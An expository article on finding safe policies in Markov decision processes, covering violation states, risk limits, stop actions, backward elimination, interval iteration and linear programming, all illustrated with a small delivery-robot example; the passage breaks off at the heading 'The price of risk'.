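# Safe policies in Markov decision processes: avoiding violation states, and the role of forced stops

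## States to avoid, policies and stop actions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The model originated in operations research in the 1950s and is now also used in ecology, economics, telecommunications and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. In the basic version, the agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as it can. In many real problems, the agent must also avoid certain situations, such as collisions, either always or nearly always. These situations are called violation states, and a policy, or rule for choosing actions, is safe if it avoids them to the required degree. How hard it is to find a safe policy depends a good deal on how one formulates this requirement and on whether the agent can always stop.

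### The model

Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. Time moves in steps. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks one of the actions available there. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. The probability of each new state and reward depends only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, which Sutton and Barto treat as a restriction on how the modeller defines states, since a state must include everything about the past that still affects the future.

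One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When the battery is low it can also go home to recharge, but this action isn't available when the battery is high because it would be pointless. The set of actions can therefore differ from state to state, which matters because many safety methods work by removing actions from that set. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can. If it searches when the battery is low, the battery may run out, in which case the robot shuts down until somebody rescues it and the reward is −3.

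A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The policy "search when high, recharge when low" always chooses the same action in a given state, but a policy may also choose between actions at random. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses a wider definition, in which the choice may depend on the whole history of states and actions so far. A policy that depends only on the current state is called memoryless.

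The agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, often with a discount. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 on the third step counts as 8.1. The discount keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. If every run ends, γ can be 1. The end of a run is usually represented by an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward, so the same infinite sum covers both finite and endless runs.

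### A delivery robot

We can compare methods using a small example in which a robot has to deliver a parcel. The robot has five possible states: Start, Aisle, Delivered, Collision and Halted. The last three are absorbing, and Collision is the violation state.

| State | Action | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | short | Delivered 0.8, Collision 0.2 | 15 if delivered |
| Start | detour | Delivered 0.7, Aisle 0.3 | 10 if delivered |
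| Start | stop | Halted 1.0 | 0 |
| Aisle | cross | Delivered 0.9, Collision 0.1 | 10 if delivered |
| Aisle | stop | Halted 1.0 | 0 |

There are no other rewards and no discounting. A run takes at most two moves. The reward is attached to the move rather than to the state Delivered, because delivering the same parcel earns 15 by the short route and 10 otherwise.

Delivered, Halted and Collision all end the run, and the transition probabilities don't distinguish between them, so the modeller has to specify how they differ. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) classifies endings by harm. A run that ends in an error state ends with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or something outside it, and any other ending is normal. By this criterion, Halted is a normal ending because nothing is broken, even though the customer doesn't get the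 parcel.

### Ways to write the rule down

The method that changes the model least is to label each state as safe or unsafe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this and define the safety requirement using the labels, leaving transitions and rewards unchanged. The labels don't determine what happens after a violation, such as whether a robot can back away from a wreck and carry on. Modellers often assume it can't and make the violation state absorbing. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* and set the reward there to zero. Even without an explicit penalty, this deters a reward-seeking agent somewhat, because it earns nothing more after the violation. The strength of the deterrent depends on how much reward the agent would otherwise have earned, which need not reflect how bad the violation is.

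A more useful device is a second number, a cost, that the modeller keeps apart from the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, add one extra absorbing state behind all the endings. The move from an error state into this extra state costs 1, and every other move costs 0. The total cost of a run, call it C, is then 1 if the run hits an error state and 0 if it doesn't. Its expectation is

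E[C] = 1 · P(C = 1) + 0 · P(C = 0) = P(C = 1),

and P(C = 1) is just the risk, the probability of ever entering a violation state under the policy in question. For the delivery robot, "short" has an expected cost of 0.2. "Detour" followed by "cross" has 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, because a collision on that route takes two pieces of bad luck. The equality looks almost too trivial to write out. Its use is that risk becomes an expected sum of the same form as the reward, and algorithms that compute one can compute the other.

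It holds only if the cost is undiscounted and counted at most once per run. If every step in an absorbing Collision state incurred the cost, the undiscounted total would grow without bound. And if the robot can leave a violation state and come back, adding the cost at each visit counts the same run several times. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) fixes the second problem with one bit of memory. The bit starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 after the first visit to a hazardous state. The cost of each visit is multiplied by the bit, so the first visit has a cost of 1 and later visits have a cost of 0.

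An alternative is to give Collision a large negative reward and maximise as usual, but Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer then doesn't know what the risk is. Suppose a collision carries a reward of −10. The short route then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10, the same as a certain delivery worth 10, so comparing the two totals doesn't reveal that the short route ends in a crash one time in five. They also think this approach is wrong in principle for some systems. In a chemical plant, the reward is the plant's yield, and it seems inappropriate to measure an explosion that may kill people on the same scale.

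Still, penalties and explicit limits are more closely related than this suggests. When reward and cost have the same discount factor, maximising ξ times the value minus the risk gives the same set of best memoryless, deterministic policies as adding a reward of −1/ξ on entry to an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki use this weighted sum to search for a policy, starting at ξ = 0, where only risk counts, and raising ξ until the risk of some state exceeds the limit. They tested the method on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them error states, in which the agent slips in a wrong direction with probability 0.21, and set the limit at 0.13. The policy that maximised reward alone scored 0.46 on average but left two further squares above the limit; the policy of lowest risk scored 0.442 and left none. Their method stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between the two that kept those squares within the limit.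 A penalty can therefore keep risk within a limit if somebody measures the risk separately and adjusts the penalty accordingly.

Some rules are about the order of events, so no single state in the original model breaks them. Suppose the delivery robot had a horn and had to sound it before crossing the aisle. The robot may be in the aisle and may cross it, but crossing without first sounding the horn breaks the rule. To capture this, the modeller adds an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of the relevant history, here with two settings, "silent" and "sounded". The modeller then forms a product by pairing every state with every setting. Aisle splits into Aisle-silent and Aisle-sounded, and crossing from Aisle-silent leads to a new violation state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the same product handles every rule in the safety part of linear temporal logic, a formal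 language for statements about the order of events. The product makes the model larger, since five states and two settings give up to ten pairs, and each further rule multiplies that number again.

Leaving relevant history out of the state can also make the risk calculation wrong. Geibel and Wysotzki encountered this problem with a feed tank whose level had to stay within bounds. If the state records only the time, the model can't account for the higher chance of an overflow after the outflow has been shut for several steps. Including past actions in the state restores the Markov property.

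### Never, rarely, or within a budget

Once the violation states are marked, we still have to decide how strictly to keep the agent out of them. The strictest requirement is that the probability of ever entering one be zero, which may be impossible to meet. Geibel and Wysotzki assume that error states cannot in general be avoided completely, and there may be no policy that satisfies a given limit on risk. The delivery robot, however, always has one policy with no risk, which is to stop at Start.

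A looser requirement allows the process to enter a violation state with probability at most p over the whole run. Robotics papers often set a minimum probability of staying safe instead. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) trains controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. It requires the machine to stay inside a safe set for an entire episode with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ corresponds to p. A limit on the whole run is stricter than the same limit on each step. If the robot runs an independent risk of 0.01 at each of a hundred steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

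The third demand is that the expected discounted cost stay below a limit d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common formulations and count this one among the most popular, largely because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the two combine easily. It suits quantities that accumulate, such as energy use in the example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where an electric car must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. But a limit on the average still allows individual trips to exceed it. If half the trips use 30 units and half use 65, the mean is 47.5, which is below a battery capacity of 50, yet half the drivers are stranded. The sensible requirement for the driver is a limit on the probability of running out.

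If violation states have a cost of 1 and the limit is exactly zero, the three demands are equivalent for any positive discount factor, because an expected sum of non-negative costs is zero only if no cost ever arises. With a limit above zero, they can differ in either direction. Repeat visits make a limit on expected cost stricter than the same limit on risk. A robot that enters a hazard zone with probability 0.1 and then spends five steps there has a risk of 0.1 and an expected visit count of 0.5, so it meets a risk limit of 0.2 but not a visit limit of 0.2. Chow and colleagues show that any policy within the visit limit is also within the same limit on risk, so this error is always on the safe side. According to Wachi and colleagues, limits on the probability of entry are hard to handle directly, so some researchers accept the stricter visit limit instead.

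Discounting instead understates the risk. At γ = 0.9, a collision ten steps from the start counts as 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, so a policy that is certain to crash at that point would pass a limit of 0.4. Geibel and Wysotzki note that discounted risk never exceeds the true risk, which makes it a poor guarantee, though they found it useful during learning. The terminology can obscure this difference. Wagener and colleagues refer to a tolerated failure probability, but they limit a weighted average of the failure probabilities over different horizons, with weights set by the discount factor.

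Mestres and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen cost can enforce a probability limit, but that cost constraints and probability constraints are not equivalent. Their conclusion is compatible with the equality of risk and expected entry cost, which requires the absorbing state (or the memory bit) and an undiscounted sum. The delivery robot meets both conditions, so limiting its risk to 0.1 allows the same policies as limiting its expected entry cost to 0.1.

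### Who or what stops the robot

"Stop" appears twice in the robot's table, and a robot standing still in the aisle may have got there in quite different ways.

The robot may have chosen to stop. Under the given rewards, a robot that only maximises reward would never do so, since stopping has a reward of 0 and every other action has a positive expected reward. But if Collision had a reward of −100, crossing would have an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the robot would choose to stop even though "cross" was still available. If Collision had a reward of −50, the robot would cross.

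A stop can also be forced, meaning that no other action is left. If a safety rule removes "cross" at Aisle, the robot has to stop there whatever the rewards are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define an MDP as having at least one action in every state, so a method that deletes actions must always leave at least one. A safe stop action meets this requirement because the method never has to delete it. Without a safe stop action, Aisle would have no permitted action, and the modeller would have to treat it as a state to avoid, although nothing bad has happened there yet.

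In the other kind of forced stop, a supervisor, human or automatic, steps in after the policy has chosen an action other than stopping. The robot, for example, had "cross" available and was about to do it. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so the supervisor belongs to the environment. Wagener and colleagues build a training method on this arrangement. When the learner proposes an action that looks too dangerous, a backup policy already known to be safe enough from the starting state takes over. The learner records a move into an absorbing state and a reward of −1. Its run is over, though the physical robot may still be rolling to a safe spot under the backup policy's control.

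## Allowing no risk: removing unsafe actions until only safe ones remain

When the risk limit is zero, we can find the safe policies by working backwards from the violation states:

1. Mark every violation state.
2. Delete every action that can lead to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

A safe policy exists if and only if the start state is still unmarked at the end. States where a run ends, such as Delivered and Halted, need an action that leads back to the same state, or step 3 would mark them.

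The procedure ends because every repetition marks at least one new state and there are only finitely many. The remaining actions are safe because from an unmarked state they lead only to unmarked states. The procedure also never deletes an action that a safe policy could use. In a marked state, every action can lead to a state marked earlier, so whatever the agent does, some chain of possible outcomes ends in a violation. If η is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the model and a state was marked in the k-th repetition, the probability of a violation within k moves is at least ηᵏ under every policy, which may be tiny but is greater than zero.

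An action that causes a collision one time in a billion is therefore just as unacceptable as one that causes a collision half the time. The procedure uses only the list of possible outcomes and ignores how likely they are. This helps when the probabilities are rough estimates, because errors in them don't affect the result as long as the list is right. But the policy can be unsafe if the list omits a possible outcome, and the procedure can rule out a useful action because of a listed outcome that never happens.

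Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, leave out the probabilities altogether. In their model, each action just has a set of possible next states. The value V(s) is 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. It is 1 at every violation state, and elsewhere

V(s) = min over actions a of (max over possible next states s′ of V(s′)).

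The maximum is there because one bad outcome makes an action unsafe, and the minimum is there because one safe action makes a state safe.

Once the unsafe actions are removed, ordinary value iteration finds the best safe policy. It starts by giving every state a value of 0, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the expected return of the best remaining action, which is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The calculation needs no safety term because the safe policies are exactly those that use only the remaining actions.

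### The delivery robot at zero risk

For the delivery robot, we first mark Collision. "Short" can lead there from Start and "cross" can lead there from Aisle, so we delete both. Start still has "detour" and "stop", and Aisle still has "stop", so there is nothing more to mark. Value iteration then gives

V(Aisle) = 0,
V(Start) = max(0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, 0) = 7.

The best safe policy is to take the detour and, if the robot ends up in the aisle, to stop there. In three runs out of ten, the robot makes this forced stop and the customer gets no parcel. "Detour" followed by "cross" is worth 9.7 with a risk of 0.03, and "short" is worth 12 with a risk of 0.2. Reducing the risk from 0.03 to zero lowers the value by 2.7, to 7.

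This loss of value hardly depends on how dangerous the crossing is. If "cross" led to a collision only one time in a thousand, we would still have to delete it, and the best safe value would still be 7. Crossing would raise the value to 9.997 at a risk of 0.0003, but a risk limit of zero would rule it out. By contrast, the collision penalty needed to make the robot stop in the aisle rises as crossing gets safer. It must exceed 90 with the original probabilities, but 9,990 if only one crossing in a thousand ends in a collision.

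### Where the robot can stop

Now suppose the robot has no stop action. We mark Collision and delete "short" and "cross" as before, but this time Aisle has no action left, so we mark it too. "Detour" can lead to Aisle, so we delete it. Start then has no action left, so no safe policy exists. The minimal risk is 0.03, which the robot achieves by taking the detour and crossing.

Removing only one of the stop actions shows which of them matters.

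| Stop available at | Actions left at Start | Best value at zero risk | Minimal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and Aisle | detour, stop | 7 | 0 |
| Aisle only | detour | 7 | 0 |
| Start only | stop | 0 | 0 |
| neither | none | no safe policy | 0.03 |

Being able to stop at Start guarantees that a safe policy exists, but that policy may be to do nothing. The robot can deliver parcels safely only because it can also stop in the aisle after something has gone wrong.

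If every state has a harmless stop action, a safe policy always exists, because no state except a violation state can run out of actions. The procedure also becomes short, since we only have to delete the actions that can lead directly to a violation. But the resulting policy may be useless. If the detour had even a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the robot would have to stop at Start and never deliver anything.

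Some learning methods assume that the agent knows a safe action in every state. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, drop this assumption because robots and self-driving cars don't always have a safe action. A car may have to slow down or change direction well before a crash becomes unavoidable. Xiong et al. call a state "potentially unsafe" if it isn't itself a violation but has no safe action left, and they find these states by backward elimination with a time limit.

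### A limited number of steps

In Xiong and colleagues' model, a run passes through exactly H states, so whether a state is safe can depend on how much of the run remains. Let U_H be the set of violation states. For each earlier step h,

U_h = U_{h+1} ∪ {states in which every action can lead to U_{h+1}}.

An action is safe at step h if it can't lead to any state in U_{h+1}, and a safe policy exists if and only if the start state is outside U₁.

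In the earlier example of the robot without stop actions, the detour is safe if only one move counts, because after one move the robot has either delivered the parcel or is in the aisle. If two moves count, Aisle is unsafe at the second step and Start is unsafe at the first. A policy can therefore count as safe with a one-move horizon even though, three times in ten, it takes the robot to a place it can't leave without risk. The horizon has to be long enough to cover the whole task. If the possible transitions are the same at every step, it is long enough once going back another step adds no new unsafe states.

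Xiong and colleagues use this recursion for an agent that initially knows neither the transitions nor the violation states. Each state has a hidden cost between 0 and 1 and is a violation state if that cost exceeds a threshold τ. On each visit, the agent observes the cost with random noise. The violation at a step is the amount by which the cost exceeds τ, or zero if it doesn't, so a low-cost step can't offset a high-cost one. For example, with τ = 0.5, two visits with costs of 0.1 and 0.9 have an average cost equal to the threshold but a total violation of 0.4.

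The SUCBVI algorithm starts by assuming that every action is safe. Before each run, it makes deliberately low estimates of the costs and works out which states seem unsafe given the transitions it has seen so far. It then runs value iteration on the actions that seem safe and follows the resulting policy. Whenever the agent reaches an unexpected state, the algorithm adds that transition to the ones it has seen. With S states, A actions and H steps per run, this can happen at most S²AH times, once for each combination of step, state, action and next state.

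The agent therefore learns to avoid violations partly by committing them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total violation over T steps is at most of order √(ST) + S²AH². When T is large, taking a hundred times as many steps raises this bound only about tenfold. If every violation state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed amount, the total stays bounded however long the agent runs. Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that keeps its loss of reward reasonably low on every problem must incur violation of about √(ST) on some problem. In their experiments, SUCBVI's reward converged to the best achievable without violations. Three algorithms that limit only the expected violation converged to policies whose expected violation was low but not zero.

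### Models too large to list

Backward elimination can run in time proportional to the number of transitions in the model. The version that Schmalz and Jain call Prop-U does this by processing each newly marked state once, looking up the actions that can lead there, instead of going through the whole model at every repetition. They adapted it from an algorithm for two-player games in which an opponent chooses the outcomes.

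But the model itself can be enormous. Schmalz and Jain want to check policies learned by neural networks. They take a state that the learned policy can reach and check whether any safe policy exists from there. If one does, but the learned policy's action can lead to an unsafe state, they have found a fault to repair. Their test problems have up to 80 whole-number variables with values up to 70. If all 80 variables can take 70 values, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ combinations. Prop-U ran out of memory while listing the violation states, before it deleted any actions. A version that compressed sets of states into binary decision diagrams ran out of memory after a few steps.

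The alternative is to search forwards from the given state for a single safe policy. An earlier algorithm, TarjanSafe, does this by depth-first search. It tries an action, follows all its possible outcomes and backs up if any of them is unsafe. If the search returns to a state it is already exploring without finding anything unsafe, the agent can safely repeat that loop forever. In a good case, the search visits only the states that the smallest safe policy can reach, which may be very few even when the full state space is enormous.

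In a bad case, TarjanSafe repeats the same work many times. Schmalz and Jain construct a problem with d layers of two states each, where every action can lead to either state in the next layer and the last layer leads back to the start. The algorithm can't confirm that any state is safe until it returns to the start, so it follows all 2ᵈ paths. With 50 layers, there are only 102 states but about 10¹⁵ paths. Schmalz and Jain state the worst case as at least 2ᵐ, where m is the number of actions. Their example has m = 2d + 2, so it supports a growth rate closer to 2^(m/2), which is still exponential.

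Their own algorithm, iPI, also works forwards, but it keeps a record of the states it has shown to be unsafe. It starts with a preferred action for each state and checks everything that could happen under those choices. If an action can lead to an unsafe state, iPI switches to the next action, and if a state has no actions left, iPI marks that state as unsafe. It repeats this until a complete pass finds nothing unsafe or the state in question is marked. Every unsuccessful pass marks at least one more state, so there can't be more passes than states.

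| Algorithm | Works from | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | violation states | number of violation states | number of transitions |
| TarjanSafe | state in question | size of the smallest safe policy | exponential |
| iPI | state in question | size of the smallest safe policy | transitions × states |

On benchmarks that included stacking blocks, transporting packages, balancing a pendulum and following a car, iPI and TarjanSafe performed about equally well, and iPI solved almost all the problems within a second. Schmalz and Jain added a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly round a repeating track forever without hitting an obstacle. This game has the same kind of long loop as their layered example, and iPI's advantage in confirming that states were safe grew exponentially. When the states were unsafe, the two algorithms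 did not differ significantly, because both could prove they were unsafe without following every path.

Backward elimination is still useful despite these results. A forward search ends with one safe policy, which may earn very little reward. Elimination finds every safe action, and value iteration needs all of them to be sure of finding the best safe policy.

### How small the risk can be

If there is no safe policy, elimination doesn't measure how large the risk is. In the robot example without stop actions, the minimal risk from Start is 0.03 and elimination marks Start as unsafe, but it would do the same if every route ended in a certain crash. SUCBVI doesn't distinguish these cases either, because in a state it classifies as unsafe, it ignores the costs and maximises reward. To choose sensibly in such a state, we need to know the minimal risk.

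Value iteration can compute this too. Let x(s) be our current estimate of the minimal risk from state s. We start with x = 1 for violation states and x = 0 for all others. In each round, every state that isn't absorbing gets the new value

x(s) ← min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′).

Without stop actions, the first round gives 0.1 for Aisle and min(0.2, 0.3 × 0) = 0 for Start. The second gives min(0.2, 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.03 for Start, and nothing changes after that. A state's value after n rounds is the lowest achievable probability of a violation within n moves. If we record only whether each value is positive, the calculation is the same as elimination, which marks Aisle in the first repetition and Start in the second.

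The robot's runs last at most two moves, so two rounds give the exact answer. When runs can go on longer, the result after any number of rounds may be too low. Suppose a robot is waiting at a busy crossing. At each step, it stays where it is with probability 0.99, collides with probability 0.005 and gets across with probability 0.005. Sooner or later it will either collide or get across, and both are equally likely, so the risk is 0.5. But after n rounds the estimate is

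xₙ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ),

which is only about 0.317 after 100 rounds.

Continuing until the values hardly change does not solve the problem. With a tolerance of 0.001, we would stop in round 162 with an estimate of 0.402, still almost 0.1 too low. If the risk limit were 0.45, we would wrongly conclude that this state meets it. The remaining error is always 99 times the last change, because the robot stays put so often that each round adds very little to the estimate.

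PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, made the same mistake when Haddad and Monmege tested it in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (2016). They used a chain of 21 states. Starting in the middle, the process is equally likely to end up at either end, so the probability of reaching a given end is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM stopped after ten steps and reported 0.000977. With a tolerance relative to the size of the values, it ran for 780 steps and reported 0.198. Both times, it reported convergence without a warning. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular programs had no reliable stopping rule for value iteration until about a decade ago.

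An estimate that is too low can also lead to the wrong action. Suppose the agent can either go to the busy crossing or take a road with a known risk of 0.4. After 100 rounds, the crossing seems safer because its estimated risk is 0.317, but its real risk is 0.5. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore insist on an upper bound when they use minimal risk to restrict an agent's actions.

### Bounds from both sides

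Haddad and Monmege's interval iteration computes an upper bound on the minimal risk alongside the lower one. The upper bound uses the same update but starts at 1 for every state whose risk isn't known to be zero. The upper bound can only fall, the lower bound can only rise, and the minimal risk always lies between them. We stop when the difference between the bounds is small enough.

For the busy crossing, the upper bound after n rounds is 0.5 × (1 + 0.99ⁿ). After 100 rounds, we know only that the risk is between 0.317 and 0.683. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.001 takes 688 rounds. On the chain of 21 states, Haddad and Monmege's program took 10,548 steps and gave an interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

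We can often stop sooner if we only want to know whether the risk limit p can be met. If the upper bound at the start state is at most p, a safe policy exists, and we can find one by choosing in each state the action with the lowest expected upper bound. If the lower bound is above p, there is no safe policy. We have to continue only while p lies between the two bounds.

Iterating from above doesn't work if the upper bound for Halted starts at 1. The only action there leads back to Halted, so every update leaves the bound at 1. For the original robot, with both stop actions, stopping would then appear as risky as a certain collision. Even with Delivered fixed at zero, the upper bound would settle at 0.1 for Aisle and 0.03 for Start, the same values as for a robot that can't stop. The true minimal risk in both states is zero.

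We therefore have to fix Halted at zero before we start. The same applies to any group of states in which the agent can stay forever without a violation, such as two parking bays between which a robot can drive back and forth. If both start at 1, each keeps the other's value at 1. Such a group is called an end component, which is a set of states, with some of their actions, that the agent need never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. When computing minimal risk, Haddad and Monmege merge all end components except the violation state into a single state with a value of zero, which is correct because the agent can avoid a violation by staying there. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) states the general result that in a model without end components, the update has just one solution, and the calculation converges to it from any starting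 values.

After the merging, Haddad and Monmege can also calculate in advance how many rounds are enough. Let η again be the smallest non-zero transition probability, and let I be a number of moves within which the agent has some chance of reaching an absorbing state, whatever it does. After nI rounds, the interval is no wider than (1 − ηᴵ)ⁿ. For the busy crossing, η is 0.005 and I is 1, so the formula gives 1,379 rounds to reach a width of 0.001, about twice as many as we need. With I = 10 and η = 0.1, it gives hundreds of billions. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) say in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that this bound is usually far too pessimistic.

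Kohlen and colleagues are concerned with errors in the software. Computers round numbers, and rounding an upper bound down could put it below the true risk. Their program therefore always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. They verified the method down to low-level code using a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their program's bounds are correct after any number of iterations, and its speed is competitive with existing tools. Rounding may still prevent the bounds from getting as close together as the user wants, so the program also has a maximum number of iterations.

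Sound value iteration, introduced in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), can be faster. It tracks the probability that the outcome is still undecided and uses it to estimate the risk from later rounds. At the busy crossing, there is a 0.005 chance of a collision in the first round and a 0.99 chance that the robot is still waiting, with the same risk r as before. So r = 0.005 + 0.99r, which gives r = 0.5 without further rounds. In an example from *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025), this method needs one round, while iterating both bounds takes 682. It is harder to apply when the agent has a choice of actions, because the policy with the lowest risk over the next few moves may not have the lowest risk overall. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration as the fastest methods they know of for computing a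 reliable upper bound, and none of the three is consistently faster than the others.

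## Allowing a small risk: linear programming over expected visits

We can use the minimal risk to check whether any policy meets the risk limit p. When p is above zero, many policies usually do, and we want the one with the highest expected reward. A constrained MDP is a problem in which we maximise one expected sum while keeping another below a limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is about these problems.

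Deleting dangerous actions no longer works, because an action that sometimes causes a collision may be acceptable if the robot takes it rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the risks it takes elsewhere. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, point out that limits on the probability of being in certain states link the decisions in different states. We therefore have to choose all the actions together. Methods such as value iteration fail because they work backwards and choose the best action for each state separately.

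### From action probabilities to expected visits

The obvious unknowns are the probabilities of the actions. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route with probability q₁ and the detour with probability q₂, and crosses with probability q₃ if it ends up in the aisle. Its risk is then

0.2q₁ + 0.3 × 0.1 × q₂q₃.

The last term multiplies two unknowns. In a longer task, the formula can multiply as many unknowns as there are moves, which makes the best policy hard to find.

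We can avoid these products by choosing different unknowns. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s during a run. The expected number of crossings is 0.3q₂q₃, so a single unknown replaces the product, and the risk becomes a weighted sum of these unknowns.

The expected visits have to be consistent with each other. The robot must leave each state that isn't absorbing as often as it enters it. If μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, this gives one equation for each such state:

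Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′),

where the sum on the right covers every state s′ and action a′. This is called flow balance. If r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward of an action, the total expected reward is Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a). For the risk, let κ(s, a) be the probability that the action leads straight into a violation state. A run can enter an absorbing violation state only once, so the risk is Σ κ(s, a) · x(s, a). Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, derive both sums in this way, by multiplying the same table of expected visits by two different lists of numbers.

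The whole problem is now

maximise Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a)
subject to flow balance in every state that isn't absorbing,
Σ κ(s, a) · x(s, a) ≤ p,
x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Everything in it is a weighted sum of the unknowns, so it is a linear program, a type of problem for which fast and reliable software has existed for decades. From the solution we recover the policy as a ratio of visits:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′ in s.

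If the policy never visits a state, the ratio is 0/0 and the policy can use any action there. Choosing the action with the lowest risk is sensible, in case the model is wrong and the robot does reach that state.

Without discounting, the program is valid if every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state. Wisniewski and Bujorianu make an equivalent assumption. Otherwise, a policy that keeps the robot driving back and forth forever has infinitely many expected visits, so no solution represents it. Flow balance also allows solutions that include visits the robot never makes. For example, if two parking bays lead to each other, a solution can assign a million visits to each, because arrivals equal departures, even if the robot never reaches either bay. If driving between the bays earned a reward, the program would have no finite maximum.

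With a discount factor γ below 1, we multiply the arrivals from other states by γ. The visits then add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), and the program is always valid, but it limits the discounted risk instead of the true risk.

### The robot at positive risk

For the delivery robot, the program has five unknowns, which we can name after the actions:

maximise 12·short + 7·detour + 9·cross
subject to short + detour + stop at Start = 1
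cross + stop in aisle = 0.3·detour
0.2·short + 0.1·cross ≤ p
and no unknown below zero.

The coefficients in the top line are expected rewards. Crossing, for example, earns 10 with probability 0.9.

Three deterministic policies matter. Taking the detour and stopping in the aisle has a risk of 0 and a reward of 7, taking the detour and crossing has 0.03 and 9.7, and taking the short route has 0.2 and 12. Stopping at Start is never best because the detour with a stop in the aisle is just as safe and earns more. The solutions for five risk limits are:

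| Risk limit p | short | detour | cross | stop in aisle | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 0.015 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8.35 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0 | 10.65 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

At p = 0.015, the robot reaches the aisle in three runs out of ten and crosses it in half of those. At p = 0.1, it takes the short route with probability 7/17 (about 0.41) and otherwise takes the detour, crossing whenever it reaches the aisle.

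The best policy randomises because no deterministic policy has a risk of exactly 0.1. The short route is too risky, and the detour with crossing uses less than a third of the permitted risk. If we plot risk against reward, the three deterministic policies are corners, and mixtures of two neighbouring policies lie on the straight line between them. The risk limit usually meets one of these lines between the corners.

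With a single risk limit, though, the robot has to randomise in at most one state, which is Aisle at p = 0.015 and Start at p = 0.1. This is because a linear program always has a best solution with no more positive unknowns than constraints, not counting the requirements that unknowns be non-negative. Our program has one constraint for each state and one for the risk. Every state the robot visits needs at least one positive unknown, so at most one state can have two, one for each action the robot chooses between.

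The risk is 0.1 only before the robot tosses its coin to choose a route. Afterwards it is either 0.2 or 0.03, and trips by the other route do not protect a pedestrian who meets the robot on the short one. The operator of a fleet that makes thousands of deliveries may care about the average. But if the limit is supposed to hold for each trip once the route is known, the best policy is to take the detour and cross, for a reward of 9.7.

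Replanning causes a related problem. At p = 0.015, the robot's risk once it is in the aisle is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, more than three times the limit. If it replanned from there with the same limit, it would cross with probability 0.15 instead of 0.5. Both probabilities are correct, but the original plan limits the risk over all runs, including the seven in ten that never reach the aisle, while the new plan limits it only over the runs that do. To replan consistently, the robot would have to keep track of how much risk it is still allowed.

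### The price of risk

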